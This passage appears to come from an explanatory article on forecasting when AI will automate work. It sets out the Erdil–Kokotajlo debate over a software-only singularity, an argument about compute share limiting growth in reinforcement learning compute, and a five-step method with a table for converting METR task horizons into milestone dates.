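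Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040. He gave this estimate in a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He expects a longer wait mainly because he doubts there will be a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI keeps making AI research more productive without any more chips or real-world data. He gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years because he doesn't think the evidence justifies more, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

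For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and can control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both results are easy to check, so his forecasts are consistent with AI mastering checkable tasks quickly and taking much longer to do complete jobs. In the worked example, if the horizon grew from 32 minutes to one year by 2040, it would double every 13 or 14 months, nearly four times the doubling time of the checkable trend. The studies of human-judged work don't show growth that slow, although they leave out many parts of real jobs.

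Kokotajlo replies that AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do to learn a skill, will disappear quickly once AI does the research. In its assessment, METR found acceleration that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain, which gives his claim some support. But Erdil doubts whether the feedback can continue through many rounds, and one doubling in the rate of progress doesn't show that it can.

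### Will growth slow as reinforcement learning takes more compute?

Another argument for longer timelines is that the recent trend in checkable fields may slow. Developers could expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total supply of chips while it used a tiny share of training compute, but they can't once it takes a large share.

Suppose total training compute grows fourfold each year, while reinforcement learning compute starts at 2% of the total and grows 16-fold each year. Its share rises to 8% after one year and 32% after two, and a third year at that pace would need 128%. Once its share can no longer rise, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about fourfold a year. If each doubling of the horizon takes a fixed number of doublings in reinforcement learning compute, the horizon's doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 7.2, close to the original seven-month trend.

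Some forecasters who made this argument in early 2026 expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It hadn't appeared by November, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months. Better algorithms can also make up for slower growth in compute, and METR's assessment suggests they have been doing so at Anthropic. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, not counting any help from AI.

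ryan_greenblatt put progress in 2025 at perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. If that was all that expanding reinforcement learning contributed, a return to the old rate would be a real slowdown but nothing like a halt.

A slowdown would also lengthen the delay caused by an existing level gap. Suppose growth in both kinds of work slows to seven months per doubling after another six months. The wait for a one-month checkable task rises from 9.5 to 13 months. For hard-to-verify work with a horizon 50 times shorter, it rises from 30 to 52 months, because most of the doublings would happen at the slower rate. But if reinforcement learning has mainly helped checkable fields, growth there would slow more than elsewhere, and hard-to-verify work might start to catch up.

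### Making and updating a forecast

A forecaster can handle the gap in five steps:

1. Describe the milestone as a task, including its length, the required success rate and who decides whether the result is acceptable.
2. Start from a horizon measured on the most similar work, even if that measurement is rougher than METR's.
3. If the closest measured work is easier, convert the difference into months by multiplying the doubling time by log₂ of the ratio between the horizons. Each factor of two costs one doubling time. Avoid discounting twice for the same thing: Naam's 33-fold ratio, for example, already includes the effects of messy and impossible tasks.
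4. For hard-to-verify work, calculate one date with the checkable doubling time and another with seven months, and give both.
5. For a whole job, take the latest date among the parts that people can't remove by reorganising the work.

The next table applies this to several milestones. The discounts assume 3.6 months per doubling.

| Milestone | Horizon to extrapolate | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| A long project that a program can check, at 50% success | METR's 27 hours | None |
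| The same project at 80% success | About 5.4 hours | 8 months |
| Code that a maintainer would merge | A horizon based on tests, divided by 2 to 6 | 4 to 9 months |
| Tasks that AI researchers delegate | About 2 hours 13 minutes, calculated from OpenAI's records | None, since this is already real work |
| Choosing research directions | No measured horizon; 32 minutes as a placeholder | 20 months, or 48 with a seven-month doubling time |
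| All white-collar work | The slowest necessary part | A wide range of dates |

OpenAI's records allow a rough check on the discounts. The 50% horizon calculated from them doubled in about five months. At that rate, a 167-hour delegated task would be 31 months after October 2026, in May 2029, which is close to the 30 months in the level-gap case. The agreement is partly luck, because the horizon in the records starts longer but grows more slowly, and the records cover only two dates.

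The most useful new evidence would come from giving successive models the same judged tasks, with the same graders and budget. If the horizon on those tasks keeps doubling every three to four months, the forecaster should drop the seven-month case. If its doubling time stays above five months while the horizon on checkable tasks keeps growing at its current pace, that would be a reason to drop the faster case. After six months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months has grown 3.2-fold and one that doubles every seven months has grown 1.8-fold, and the error in a single model's score could hide that difference. After a year, the figures are 10-fold and 3.3-fold.

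The same comparison on METR's checkable tasks would test the compute-share argument. If the doubling time rises towards seven months during 2027, every date in the forecast should move back, with those for hard-to-verify work moving furthest. If the 80% horizon on real work stays near 15 minutes while the 50% horizon keeps growing, dates for jobs that people can leave to AI unsupervised should also move back, even if the headline trend continues.

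Evidence about automated research could move the forecast dates earlier or later. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If that share keeps rising and models improve faster on both judged and checkable tasks, AI is speeding up its own development as the short forecasts require. If the share rises but progress on judged tasks doesn't speed up, the slow parts of the work still limit its overall speed.
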